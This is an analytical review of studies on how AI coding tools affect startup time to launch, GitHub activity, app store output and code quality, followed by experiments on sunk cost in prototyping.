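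The starting date is also rough. Cao and Bhatia use the first sign that a website's domain existed, but people may register a domain years before they start work on the idea, or after they have a working prototype. This would mostly add noise if founders' habits had stayed the same. But if a founder who used to register a domain and then build for three months now builds with an AI tool first and registers the domain the day before launch, the recorded time falls from three months to almost nothing, even if building still takes three months. Conversely, if AI cuts three months of building to a week, but all of that work happens before the domain exists, the records show no gain.

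### An estimate of about one month

Cao and Bhatia compared 85 Product Hunt categories using difference-in-differences. They had no record of which founders used AI, so they looked at how many launches in each category since 2021 were hosted on a website builder's own address, such as one ending in replit.app. They treated the 42 categories with the highest shares as more exposed to AI and the other 43 as less exposed. The AI period began in July 2022, just after GitHub Copilot's public release. Their regression was

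log(median months to launch + 1) = β × exposed × after + category effect + quarter effect + error.

The category effect accounts for lasting differences between kinds of product, and the quarter effect accounts for changes that affected every category. "Exposed" and "after" are each 1 or 0, so β measures the extra change in the more exposed categories once AI tools had spread.

The estimate of β was −0.172, with a standard error of 0.074, based on 1,770 combinations of category and quarter between early 2020 and mid-2025. Cao and Bhatia describe this as a 17 percent reduction. More exactly, the median plus one month fell by about 16 percent. In a category with a median of five months, that would reduce the median to about four. The 95 percent interval runs from about 3.4 to 4.8 months, so the median could fall by as much as seven weeks or as little as five days.

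The timing fits an effect of AI. The two groups of categories followed similar trends before July 2022 and didn't clearly separate until early 2023, about when ventures that used the new tools from the start would have begun to launch.

Time to launch also fell somewhat in the less exposed categories, where founders could use the same tools, so the comparison probably understates AI's effect. Suppose AI cut time to launch from ten months to seven in the more exposed categories and from ten to 8.5 in the others. The comparison would show a reduction of 18 percent, although AI had saved 30 percent in the more exposed categories.

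Other changes in the exposed categories could have the opposite effect. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, founders started many products built around a language model. Some of these may be quick to build because the model provides most of what the customer pays for, so they would launch sooner even if coding assistants hadn't saved their founders any time.

The exposure measure counts launches up to mid-2025, which could exaggerate the effect of AI. If founders in some category began launching simple sites faster for an unrelated reason, and used website builders to do it, that category would be more likely to count as exposed. But Cao and Bhatia's time-to-launch sample excludes products that were still on a builder's address. Those products may well have been among the quickest to launch, so excluding them could make the estimate too small.

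### Faster founders or different founders

First launches also rose 42 percent more in the exposed categories than in the others. Cao and Bhatia attribute this partly to faster development, but extra launches can lower the median time even if nobody works faster.

The median time to launch can fall even if AI doesn't speed up any of the ventures that would have launched without it. For example, if five ventures in a category take 2, 4, 5, 8 and 12 months to launch, the median is five months. If AI then enables two more founders to launch very simple products in one month each, the median of the seven times is four months. Launches have risen by 40 percent and the median has fallen by a month, and both changes are close to what the study found.

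A boom in new ventures can have a similar effect for a while, even if they launch no faster than earlier ventures. Suppose ten ventures start every month, of which five take two months to launch and five take a year. In a normal month, half of the launches are quick ones. If 20 ventures start every month from January, with the same split, two-thirds of the launches from March to December will be quick, because the slow half of the new ventures won't launch until the following year.

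Founders may still have gotten faster, but these two examples show why we can't read the 17 percent as the time AI saved a typical founder. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare similar founders working on similar ideas, or at least follow everyone who started a venture in a given month, including those who never launched.

### Rating 310 kinds of product

In a May 2026 revision of the paper, Cao and Bhatia replaced the exposure measure and focused on which new ventures lasted rather than how long they took to launch.

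| | November 2025 version | May 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Ventures | 59,642 | 45,226 |
| Launch dates | Early 2020 to mid-2025 | January 2021 to December 2024 |
| Grouping | 85 Product Hunt categories | 310 product segments |
| Exposure to AI | Share of launches on website builders | Rating by an AI model |
| Start of AI period | July 2022 | October 2022 |
| Change in time to launch | 17% shorter | No estimate in the main results |

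Cao and Bhatia formed the segments from the descriptions of more than 60,000 products launched between 2019 and mid-2022. They used a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped products with similar numbers. They assigned each later launch to the segment that best matched its description.

They then picked 10 to 15 products from each segment and had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rate from 0 to 4 how much of each product someone could build by vibe coding. They grouped the segments by median rating. By these ratings, AI could build nearly all of a typical product in about 100 segments (a median of 4) and part of one in about 157 (2 or 3). The remaining 53 or so, where AI could build little, were the comparison group. The AI period began in October 2022, when the coding platform Replit released an AI assistant called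 Ghostwriter.

All of the rated products launched before the AI period, so later launches couldn't affect a segment's rating, a clear improvement on counting website builders. But the model rated products only from short descriptions, which can make a product sound easier to build than it is. Random errors of this kind would make the groups more alike and tend to shrink the estimated differences between them. The ratings may also reflect AI's abilities in 2025 better than its abilities in 2022. If so, for much of the period AI could build only part of some products in the "nearly all" group, and that group's results would be weaker evidence of what happens when AI can build the whole product.

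### Which of the extra launches lasted

Launches rose in both exposed groups compared with the segments where AI could build little. Cao and Bhatia then counted only the ventures they call economically viable, meaning those whose websites still had visitors a year after launch.

| How much AI could build | All first launches | 95% interval | Launches with visitors a year later | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
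| Nearly all | 15% more | 4% to 26% more | 5% more | 5% fewer to 15% more |
| Part | 19% more | 8% to 30% more | 11% more | 1% to 21% more |

The number of lasting ventures rose by 11 percent where AI could do part of the work, but showed no statistically significant rise where AI could do nearly all of it. The extra products in the second group may have lost all their visitors within a year. Cao and Bhatia suggest that people may not need a product they could easily make themselves, or that such products tend to be simpler and worse.

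The evidence for this is weaker than the contrast between 11 percent and "no significant rise" suggests. Across the whole sample, only about 42 percent of launches still had visitors a year later. If the extra launches in the "nearly all" group had survived at that rate, the estimate for lasting ventures would have been roughly 12 percent, based on the sample averages. That is below 15 percent because the regression adds one to every count, which matters more when counts are small. The interval includes both 12 percent and zero, so the extra products may have failed unusually often or done about as well as other launches. The intervals for the two groups also overlap heavily.

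The visitor figures also can't distinguish a founder who learned within a month that nobody wanted the product, which is a useful result for a prototype, from one who spent a year hoping for customers. The figures are estimated from a large sample of internet users, so a product with a few loyal users could show no visitors.

Ventures that lasted had usually taken longer to launch. For a typical segment and month, the median time from website to launch was eight months among ventures that still had visitors a year later, and six months among all ventures. These figures only describe the sample and don't cover exactly the same segments and months. But they are consistent with a growing number of simple, short-lived products causing part of any fall in time to launch.

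The rise in lasting ventures came almost entirely from teams with at least one founder who had a technical degree or had recently worked in a technical job. Where AI could do part of the work, these teams launched 11 percent more lasting ventures, while the estimate for other teams was 1 percent. Cao and Bhatia did test this difference, and chance is very unlikely to explain it. In the earlier version, they found that total launches rose by similar amounts whether or not the main founder had a technical background. Perhaps AI helps many people reach a first launch, but technical knowledge still matters for the parts AI can't build. This is a guess, because the two versions group products differently.

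The 2026 results stop at December 2024, before agents came into wide use. The time-to-launch estimate runs to June 2025, but a venture that launched that month after the median five months would have started in January. Both results therefore mostly concern autocomplete, chat assistants and early app builders. Newer agents have probably reduced build time further, but they may not have reduced time to launch as much, since coding is only part of the work before a launch.

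### A trial with startups that all had AI

With a randomized trial, researchers don't have to guess which ventures AI affected. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered one in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, with startups in the AI Founder Sprint, an online programme run by the business school INSEAD. *Mapping AI into Production*, which covers 515 startups, reported the results in March 2026.

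According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, every startup in the trial received access to leading AI models, credits to use them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The trial therefore tested whether founders benefit from learning where AI could fit into their business, not whether development is faster with AI tools than without them.

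Startups that studied the cases found 44 percent more uses for AI, especially in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment, while their demand for labour didn't change. Kim and colleagues planned to measure demand for investment and labour by asking about expectations, so the investment figure reflects what founders thought they would need, not what they raised.

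The revenue gains were largest among the top 10 percent of startups, so the result doesn't mean that a typical startup nearly doubled its sales. As an extreme example, suppose ten startups without the case studies earn $1,000 each. Among ten with them, nine earn $1,000 and one earns $10,000. Average revenue is 1.9 times as high in the second group, but nine of its ten startups gained nothing. The real gains were probably less concentrated than this, since more startups in the treated group also found paying customers.

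The task result comes closest to measuring speed. If hours were equal and tasks were similar in size, it would mean about 11 percent less time per task, but a task could be anything that moved the business forward.

Kim and colleagues registered no outcome that measures development time or counts prototypes. They planned to record only whether each startup had launched a product, so a launch in the first week would count the same as one in the last. Some startups had already launched before the programme began. Another planned outcome was whether a startup had pivoted, or moved away from its original idea. A team may decide to pivot at the end of an iteration, but a yes-or-no record doesn't show how many versions it tried first or how long each took.

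The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard gives one example with a timeframe. A startup with no technical staff built an AI system that classified documents, checked compliance and priced bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 from four customers during the ten-week programme. Four paying customers are better evidence of demand than a finished prototype. But the institute doesn't say when the first version was ready, and it presumably chose this example because the startup did well.

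The same design could measure prototyping fairly directly if the researchers also recorded iteration times for startups that hadn't launched anything yet. Random assignment would then deal with the main weakness of the Product Hunt estimate, because AI couldn't change which founders were in the sample.

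## GitHub records: how much extra code becomes released software

Launch dates show little about the work before a launch, but GitHub, the main site where developers store and share code, records much of that work as it happens. Demirer and colleagues used its records to follow more than 100,000 developers from before they adopted an AI coding tool until 30 weeks afterwards. GitHub doesn't record working hours, so they could count output but not measure build or iteration times.

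Besides lines of code, they counted commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (changes submitted for review), repositories and releases. A repository holds the files and history of one project. A release is a numbered version of the software, published for people to use.

### Comparing each adopter with a developer from the year before

Microsoft supplied records of who had subscribed to Copilot and which features they used. Other tools leave public traces. Claude Code, for example, reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so Demirer and colleagues dated adoption from a developer's first edit to such a file.

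Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer from the year before who had made a similar number of commits in the previous 11 weeks. They divided each person's weekly output by that person's own earlier average, which gives an occasional contributor as much weight as a full-time programmer. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but their combined output rises by only 11 percent.

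The least active developers had the largest percentage gains. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217 percent in the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent in the most active quarter. But the least active quarter had averaged about 0.4 commits a week, so a 217 percent gain for a developer at that average is less than one extra commit a week.

### From lines of code to releases

Autocomplete raised weekly commits by about 40 percent. Supervised agents bring the cumulative gain to about 140 percent, and agents that work alone bring it to 180 percent. These totals are sums of separate estimates, because Demirer and colleagues did not follow one group through all three generations of tools. The autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022, and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025.

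The gains shrink at later stages. With all three generations of tools, developers worked on about 50 percent more projects and had about 30 percent more releases. The last column of the table shows the same estimates for Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run the same way on different computers.

| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | All three | Docker |
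|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% | 22% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% | 12% |

The figure for projects counts the different repositories a developer committed to in a week, including old ones and other people's, so it doesn't mean that developers started 50 percent more projects.

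For each week, the release figure counts how many of the repositories a developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks published a release. If someone uses an agent to send a small fix to a project that already publishes every week, their count goes up, although AI caused no extra release. On the other hand, a release with three times as many new features as usual still counts as one.

The effect on releases also varies between tools. Releases rose by 29 percent among people who adopted Claude Code, and by 38 percent among those who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent, most of whom also used supervised agents. Among Codex adopters, the estimated increase was 0.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 8 percent fewer releases to 9 percent more, even though their own commits nearly doubled. This variation makes the 20 percent average for supervised agents a poor prediction for any particular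 team. It doesn't show which tool is best, because, as Demirer and colleagues warn, different kinds of developers may choose different tools.

### Did busy developers simply adopt AI?

Demirer and colleagues used Docker and GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, to check whether people simply adopt tools at busy times. Docker is a particularly good comparison because they detected its adoption the same way as Claude Code's, from a file in a repository. Commits jumped after people adopted either tool, then fell back. They settled 23 percent above the comparison group for Docker, and the estimate for GitHub Pro was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Even if all of Docker's 23 percent came from people adopting it at busy times, supervised agents would still have raised commits by about 86 percent.

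The check is much less reassuring for releases. Docker adopters had 12 percent more releases, a larger increase than autocomplete users had. Subtracting that from the 20 percent for supervised agents leaves about 8 percent, and both estimates are so imprecise that the true difference could be zero. This probably subtracts too much, since Docker may itself help people release software and some of its 2025 adopters presumably used AI as well. Still, the 30 percent total for releases could be much too high.

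Other evidence supports a real effect on coding. The gains from agents lasted for the full 30 weeks, while the initial bursts after adopting Docker or GitHub Pro faded within about five weeks. Among the earliest Claude Code adopters, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. A busy spell that began months earlier wouldn't explain this rise.

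Demirer and colleagues also compare their 36 percent rise in commits from autocomplete with the 26 percent rise in pull requests in the company experiments. They estimate that pull requests rose by only 11 percent, though the experiments were too imprecise to rule out a rise that small.

### The weak-link account

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI hasn't sped up. Someone still has to review a change, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release. If every stage is essential, the stages with the least capacity, which economists call weak links, limit the final output, however much code the earlier stages produce.

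The limit is stricter when the elasticity of substitution is lower. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, plenty of extra code could largely make up for a lack of reviewing. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions. METR assumed a value of 2 in its illustration about Anthropic researchers, which would make extra code far more useful.

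A simple version has two inputs with equal weights:

Y = (0.5A^−3 + 0.5H^−3)^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, A is AI-assisted output such as code, and H is human effort. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If A and H both start at 1, Y is also 1.

| AI-assisted output (A) | Human effort (H) | Finished output (Y) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 | 21% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.24 | 24% |
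| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 | 26% |
| Unlimited | 1.1 | 1.39 | 39% |

Doubling A raises output by 21 percent, but even unlimited A raises it by only 26 percent. At that limit, more code adds no output, but 10 percent more human effort still raises output by 10 percent, from 1.26 to 1.39 times its original level.

If the elasticity were 0.5, this formula would become Amdahl's law for a process that is half coding, and unlimited A would double output. The estimate of 0.25 therefore implies a smaller gain than the arithmetic for the five-day iteration. But the 26 percent limit assumes that human effort, H, stays fixed, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge is a significant simplification. A developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

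The two-input formula also simplifies the model that Demirer and colleagues used, which has six layers, from lines of code to releases. Each layer combines the output of the layer below (weight about 0.75) with human effort (weight about 0.25). They chose the weights and the elasticity to fit the autocomplete results. Starting from 228 percent more lines of code, these rounded values give increases of 54 percent for files (51 percent when estimated from the data), 30 for commits (36), 19 for pull requests (11), 13 for repositories (14) and 9 for releases (10). In this model, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent.

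The model fits decently, but that is weak evidence that human effort causes the decline, because a model with two adjustable numbers can match many steadily shrinking series. Docker adopters show a similar decline, from 183 percent more lines to 12 percent more releases, without an AI tool to explain it. Agents also raised commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help directly with the later stages, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents improve.

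In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests that companies could ease the limit by making teams smaller, moving people to the later stages, or using AI to summarise meetings and reduce the paperwork around approvals.

A team may not need to review prototype code it plans to throw away, so code review limits prototyping less than it limits the public projects behind the 0.25 estimate. The bottleneck is more likely to be user testing, because a team can't learn whether users want a version that no user has tried. If it can test two versions a week, using AI to build six will leave four untested.

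### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in four software marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 a month. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase.

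Total use of the new products did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings on Apple's store, or downloads on Google Play and Chrome, that each month's new apps and extensions received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google Play and continued to fall for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

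Demirer and colleagues conclude from these rising shares that the extra apps aren't giving people niche products that suit them better. That seems too strong, because a smaller share of a larger total can still be more apps. If 21 percent of 50,000 new Apple apps get at least ten ratings, that is 10,500 apps. At 14 percent, 75,000 new apps would produce the same number, and 100,000 would produce 14,000. More apps than before may be finding a small audience, even though total ratings haven't grown.

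Later figures also show supply growing much faster than use. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Apple's store gained about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). Downloads rose by only 2 percent in that half-year (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). In the third quarter, worldwide app downloads were 37.6 billion, 0.1 percent more than a year earlier (吳, 2026, *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*). But these download totals include old apps, so they wouldn't change if people downloaded a new app in place of an old one.

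Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse than earlier ones or just as good but harder to find. The difference matters to a founder who publishes an app as a test, because three months without a rating could mean that people didn't want it or that they never saw it. The second explanation becomes more likely as stores fill up. So AI could make this kind of prototype quicker to build but make the result less informative about demand, in which case the founder would need another test before deciding.

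### What prototypes leave behind on GitHub

Counting commits and lines of code probably overstates the gain in prototyping, because failed attempts to fix code can add to both. The research-software catalogue, for example, was a single product that took 54 commits.

Release counts probably understate the effect on prototyping. Many prototypes are built only to answer a question, and a team can put a web prototype online without publishing a release on GitHub. Demirer and colleagues also had to exclude from the release estimate anyone with no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption, because they couldn't calculate a percentage change from zero. That removed about 88 percent of the agent adoptions in their sample, including those of people who then used an agent to release their first software.

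For all the GitHub estimates, Demirer and colleagues could see only the main branch of public repositories, although developers often try out ideas on separate branches. They also left out tools such as Replit and Lovable, which are aimed mainly at people who aren't developers. Many founders and designers who build prototypes with AI would therefore not appear in the data.

New repositories are in some ways a better sign of prototyping, because people often create one when they start a product, even if they never release it. The number of new public repositories on GitHub grew steadily from 2019 to 2024. Growth then sped up in early 2025, though less than it did for merged pull requests. But this count covers the whole site and has no comparison group. Demirer and colleagues also noticed that many people create repositories only to try out a coding tool. The count can also miss prototypes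 that share a repository or are kept private.

Coding agents are common in new projects. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, a follow-up to *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) examined 12,794 projects created after late August 2025. They estimate that 72 to 76 percent used coding agents, compared with 26 to 33 percent of older projects. Where they could measure the share of commits made with AI help, it was close to 30 percent in the typical new project, about three times the share in older ones.

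This makes it more plausible that agents contributed to the rise in new repositories, but the sample contains few quick prototypes because each project needed at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars, which are bookmarks from other users. Many of the new projects were also tools for AI agents, so some of the rise may have come from AI giving people something new to build rather than helping them build faster.

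A better measure would apply the matched comparison to the number of repositories each developer creates, including private ones. Even then, a new repository would show only that someone had started building, not whether they had tested the result or made a decision.

### Speed and quality in established repositories

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, January 2026) studied whole repositories instead of individual developers. It used difference-in-differences to compare open-source repositories that had begun accepting pull requests from coding agents with similar repositories that had not. In 401 of the adopting repositories, there was no trace of an AI code editor. In 117 others, developers had used one before adopting an agent.

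| Average change after agents arrived | No AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 36% more | 3% more (not significant) |
| Lines added | 77% more | 6% fewer (not significant) |
| Warnings about possible faults | 18% more | 19% more (not significant) |
| Code complexity | 35% more | 43% more |

In repositories where agents were the first visible AI tool, commits more than doubled in the first month, then the gain shrank. In repositories that already used an AI editor, commits rose briefly, then fell to about 35 percent below the expected level by the sixth month. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the AI editors had already produced most of the easy gains. But the second group is small, and the 95 percent interval for its average change in commits runs from about 14 percent fewer to 23 percent more.

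A 36 percent gain for a repository is compatible with a 109 percent gain for a developer. If one of three equally active contributors doubles their commits, the repository's total rises by only a third. Developers can also spread their extra work over several repositories.

The quality results are more consistent across the two groups. Complexity, here meaning how hard the code is for a person to follow, rose by about 39 percent on average, and an automatic checker found about 18 percent more possible faults. Agents may not have caused all of these increases. In the repositories that had already used an AI editor, complexity was unusually high two months before the first pull request from an agent. Agarwal and colleagues list this as a limitation.

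More complex code doesn't necessarily need changing sooner. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of merged code in 215 open-source repositories and found that developers did not modify agents' lines sooner than human ones. With each pull request weighted equally, an agent's line that hadn't yet been changed was about 17 percent less likely to change at any given time than a comparable human line. The agents' code may have worked well, or people may have avoided touching code they hadn't written. The sample includes only code that maintainers had accepted.

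The repositories in Agarwal and colleagues' study were typically between two and a half and three years old, so the speed estimates are weak evidence of how quickly a team can build a first version from scratch. The complexity estimates may matter more for later versions, because tangled code can slow every later round if the team keeps building on the prototype. It has almost no effect if the team throws the prototype away after one test.

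## Sunk cost in prototyping: the experiments before AI

But people often find it hard to throw away a prototype they have worked on. One reason is the sunk-cost effect, which Arkes and Blumer (1985) define in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* as a greater tendency to continue with something after investing money, effort or time in it. In prototyping, it can bias the decision at the end of an iteration toward keeping the current prototype.

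### Season tickets and an unfinished plane

Arkes and Blumer tested the effect on the first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre for 1982–83. The ticket seller charged each person the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8, chosen at random. Everyone could then see the same plays at no further charge, so the price they had paid shouldn't have affected how often they went. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who had bought tickets as couples, and counted the ticket stubs of the other 54.

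Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, each group used about two tickets per person and the differences were not significant, so the effect seems to have faded after about six months.

This famous result is fairly fragile. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With the stricter two-sided test, neither difference from the full-price group would quite be significant. If people were trying to get their money's worth, it is also odd that those who had paid $13 behaved like those who had paid $8.

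The answers to a hypothetical question were much more lopsided. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar can't detect. With the project 90 percent complete, another firm starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 percent of the money to finish the plane. In another version, the company had spent nothing on the plane, and an employee proposed using its last $1 million to build one. Only 10 of 60 other students agreed.

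In another version, students also estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41 percent if the company had already invested and 34 percent if it hadn't. If the same thing happens with prototypes, builders may interpret lukewarm user test results too favorably.

Finishing a nearly complete plane is also less risky than starting a new one, which could justify part of the gap. Arkes and Blumer accept that their more complicated stories allow other explanations. In a simpler question, they asked 61 students to imagine they had already paid for two ski trips on the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Thirty-three chose the $100 trip.

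### A prototype that took ten days

The students broke the basic economic rule that only future costs and benefits should affect a decision. Suppose a team has spent ten days on a prototype and users dislike it. The team could spend four more days fixing it, with a 30 percent chance of producing something users want, or six days building a different design, with a 60 percent chance. Success would be worth 20 days of work.

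| Option | Expected benefit | Future cost | Net value | Net value after subtracting the ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the prototype | 6 days | 4 days | 2 days | −8 days |
| Build the other design | 12 days | 6 days | 6 days | −4 days |
| Stop | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days | −10 days |

The ten days are gone under every option, so the other design is better by four days whether or not the team subtracts them from both. A team that says "switching would waste ten days of work" mistakenly subtracts them only from the other design. This in effect values that design at 6 − 10 = −4 days, which makes the fix look better.

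Past work can still matter because it affects future work. The fix takes only four days because the team has already done the other ten. If the other design took 12 days instead of six, its net value would be zero and the team should fix the prototype. So keeping an old design is not necessarily a mistake. IESE Business School gives the example of the novelist John le Carré, whose editor kept buying his work after two books with modest sales and eventually got a bestseller. That is one success picked in hindsight, but early failures can build skills that make later success more likely.

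Arkes and Blumer think people continue mainly because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted something. They also draw on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, in which each additional loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose losing x days feels as bad as √x. For a team that has just started, four days of work feel like a loss of √4, or 2. For a team that has already lost ten days, four more add only about 0.6 (√14 − √10). If the team thinks of the other design as a separate project, its six days feel like √6, or about 2.4. The four-day fix then feels only about a quarter as bad as the new design, although it takes two-thirds as long.

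### Why studies of physical models disagreed

Engineers often build rough physical models while looking for ideas. In *Cognitive Effects of Physical Models in Engineering Idea Generation*, a doctoral thesis at Texas A&M University, Viswanathan (2012) describes a disagreement among researchers about whether this causes design fixation, in which designers stay close to an existing example or an earlier idea. Kiriyama and Yamamoto watched designers at work and reported that building models reduced the variety of their ideas. In an experiment by Youmans, people who built their ideas copied fewer features from an example. Viswanathan's own earlier experiment, in which students designed paper clips, found no sign that building models from steel wire made ideas less novel or varied than sketching did.

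Viswanathan noticed that the designers who seemed fixated had been working on more complicated problems, where each model took much longer to build. Bending wire takes almost no time, so a designer can easily drop the result and try something else. Perhaps the time spent building caused the fixation, and models that were quick to build would not cause it.

Viswanathan and Linsey (2013), in *Role of Sunk Cost in Engineering Idea Generation*, tested this by varying the cost of building while keeping the design problem the same. The thesis describes the experiment in more detail. The researchers asked 110 engineering students to think of as many ways as possible to hold ten sheets of paper together without damaging them, and randomly assigned 22 students to each of five groups:

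- One group only sketched ideas.
- One group sketched ideas and built them from nine-inch pieces of steel wire.
- One group sketched ideas and built them from plastic, which meant carving a mould, heating plastic pellets in water and pressing them into shape.
- Two groups watched a training video about wire or plastic and knew they would build with it later, but only sketched while thinking of ideas.

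The last two groups were included to test whether knowing a material's limits is enough to narrow people's ideas. The sketching groups had an hour and 45 minutes to think of ideas, and the building groups had two hours and 20 minutes. Before the experiment, an independent judge checked that plastic could reproduce more than 90 percent of an earlier set of wire designs, though at a larger scale.

### How they scored the paper clips

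Reviewers sorted the ideas into categories of similar designs. An idea counted as more novel if few other ideas resembled it, and a student's variety score was the share of all categories that the student's ideas covered. Low scores would suggest fixation. The researchers also measured what percentage of each student's ideas worked.

Reviewers often couldn't tell from a sketch how a clip was meant to work. When two reviewers scored the sketches, their agreement was only 0.71 for novelty and 0.73 for variety, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they sorted the physical models, agreement rose to 0.83 and 0.86. The thesis therefore reports both sets of results.

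| Comparison | Sketches: novelty | Sketches: variety | Models: novelty | Models: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire against sketching only | Lower | Lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Plastic against sketching only | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Plastic against wire | Lower (p = 0.08) | No clear difference (p = 0.35) | Lower (p < 0.04) | Lower |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if building with plastic and building with wire had the same effect. For the novelty of sketches, Viswanathan counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant. The result was 0.08, which would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05 that the thesis uses for variety.

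Sketching and building gave different results mainly because students who only sketched drew some ideas, often novel ones, that nobody could build from the materials, such as clips that used magnetism or electricity. When the researchers counted only buildable ideas, students who built with wire did about as well as students who only sketched, and students who built with plastic did worse. Knowing the limits of a material made no clear difference. Viswanathan and Linsey conclude that physical models don't inherently cause fixation, and that the sunk cost of building them plays a vital part in it.

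Another explanation is that building with plastic left less time for ideas. If one student bends a wire clip every 10 minutes and another moulds a plastic clip every 28 minutes, the first makes 14 clips in 140 minutes and the second makes five. If every clip belongs to a new category, out of 50 possible categories, their variety scores are 28 and 10 percent, even though neither student is attached to a design. Novelty could fall for a similar reason if people tend to think of common ideas first. Viswanathan says that students didn't run out of ideas in the time available, so the time lost to building could well have affected the scores.

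Unlike the people given the airline question, the students also never had to choose between keeping a clip and dropping it, and they could start a new design whenever they liked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people explore less when building is slow, but weaker evidence that they do so because they hate to waste their work.

Either explanation supports Viswanathan and Linsey's advice to build early models from materials that take little time, money and effort. Another suggestion in the thesis is to have a second person build the models so the designer has less effort to lose, which is similar to designers now asking an AI tool to write code.

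### Projects outside the laboratory

Viswanathan then looked for the same pattern in ten graduate student team projects, most of them sponsored by companies, and in published accounts of the development of award-winning products, such as a manual citrus juicer. The thesis compares features that designers had tested with a model to features they hadn't, looking at how often the designers changed each kind and whether the changes improved the design.

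Most changes were improvements, and most resulted from tests. Viswanathan takes this as support for both parts of the theory: that models correct designers' mistaken beliefs about how something will work, and that fixated designers leave alone whatever they didn't test with the model.

The first part is convincing, but designers would change tested features more often even without any attachment, because tests reveal faults. Neither measure records how much designers invested in building a model. The projects therefore show that models help designers find problems in realistic work, but provide little evidence about sunk cost.

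Building physical models also helped students in the laboratory. Those who built their paper clips produced a higher percentage of working designs than those who only sketched, and wire worked better than plastic. In Viswanathan's earlier experiment, the percentage fell again once students went back to sketching, so they seem to have needed the wire itself to see what would work.

Building a model can also reduce fixation on somebody else's idea. In another of Viswanathan's experiments, students saw a flawed example of a stunt car made partly of LEGO blocks. Many copied the blocks into their first designs, but they relied on them somewhat less in their final designs, after building. Prototyping can therefore weaken designers' attachment to an example, though it may also make them attached to their own work.

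### Is time a sunk cost?

Most of the cost of a software prototype is people's time, and psychologists disagree about whether sunk time has the same effect as sunk money. Soman argued in 2001 that its effect is weaker because people can't store or replace time, find it harder to add up, and don't routinely keep accounts of it as they do with money.

In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated two of Soman's main studies with 821 Americans. In one, participants chose between theatre and concert tickets that had cost different amounts of time or money. In the other, they chose a project to work on, and the researchers told only some of them that they had already invested in one. The table gives the strength of each effect on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95 percent intervals.

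| Effect | Soman | Petrov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets: difference between time and money | 0.61 (0.43 to 0.78) | 0.38 (0.31 to 0.45) |
| Projects: money already spent | 0.32 (0.12 to 0.52) | 0.23 (0.14 to 0.33) |
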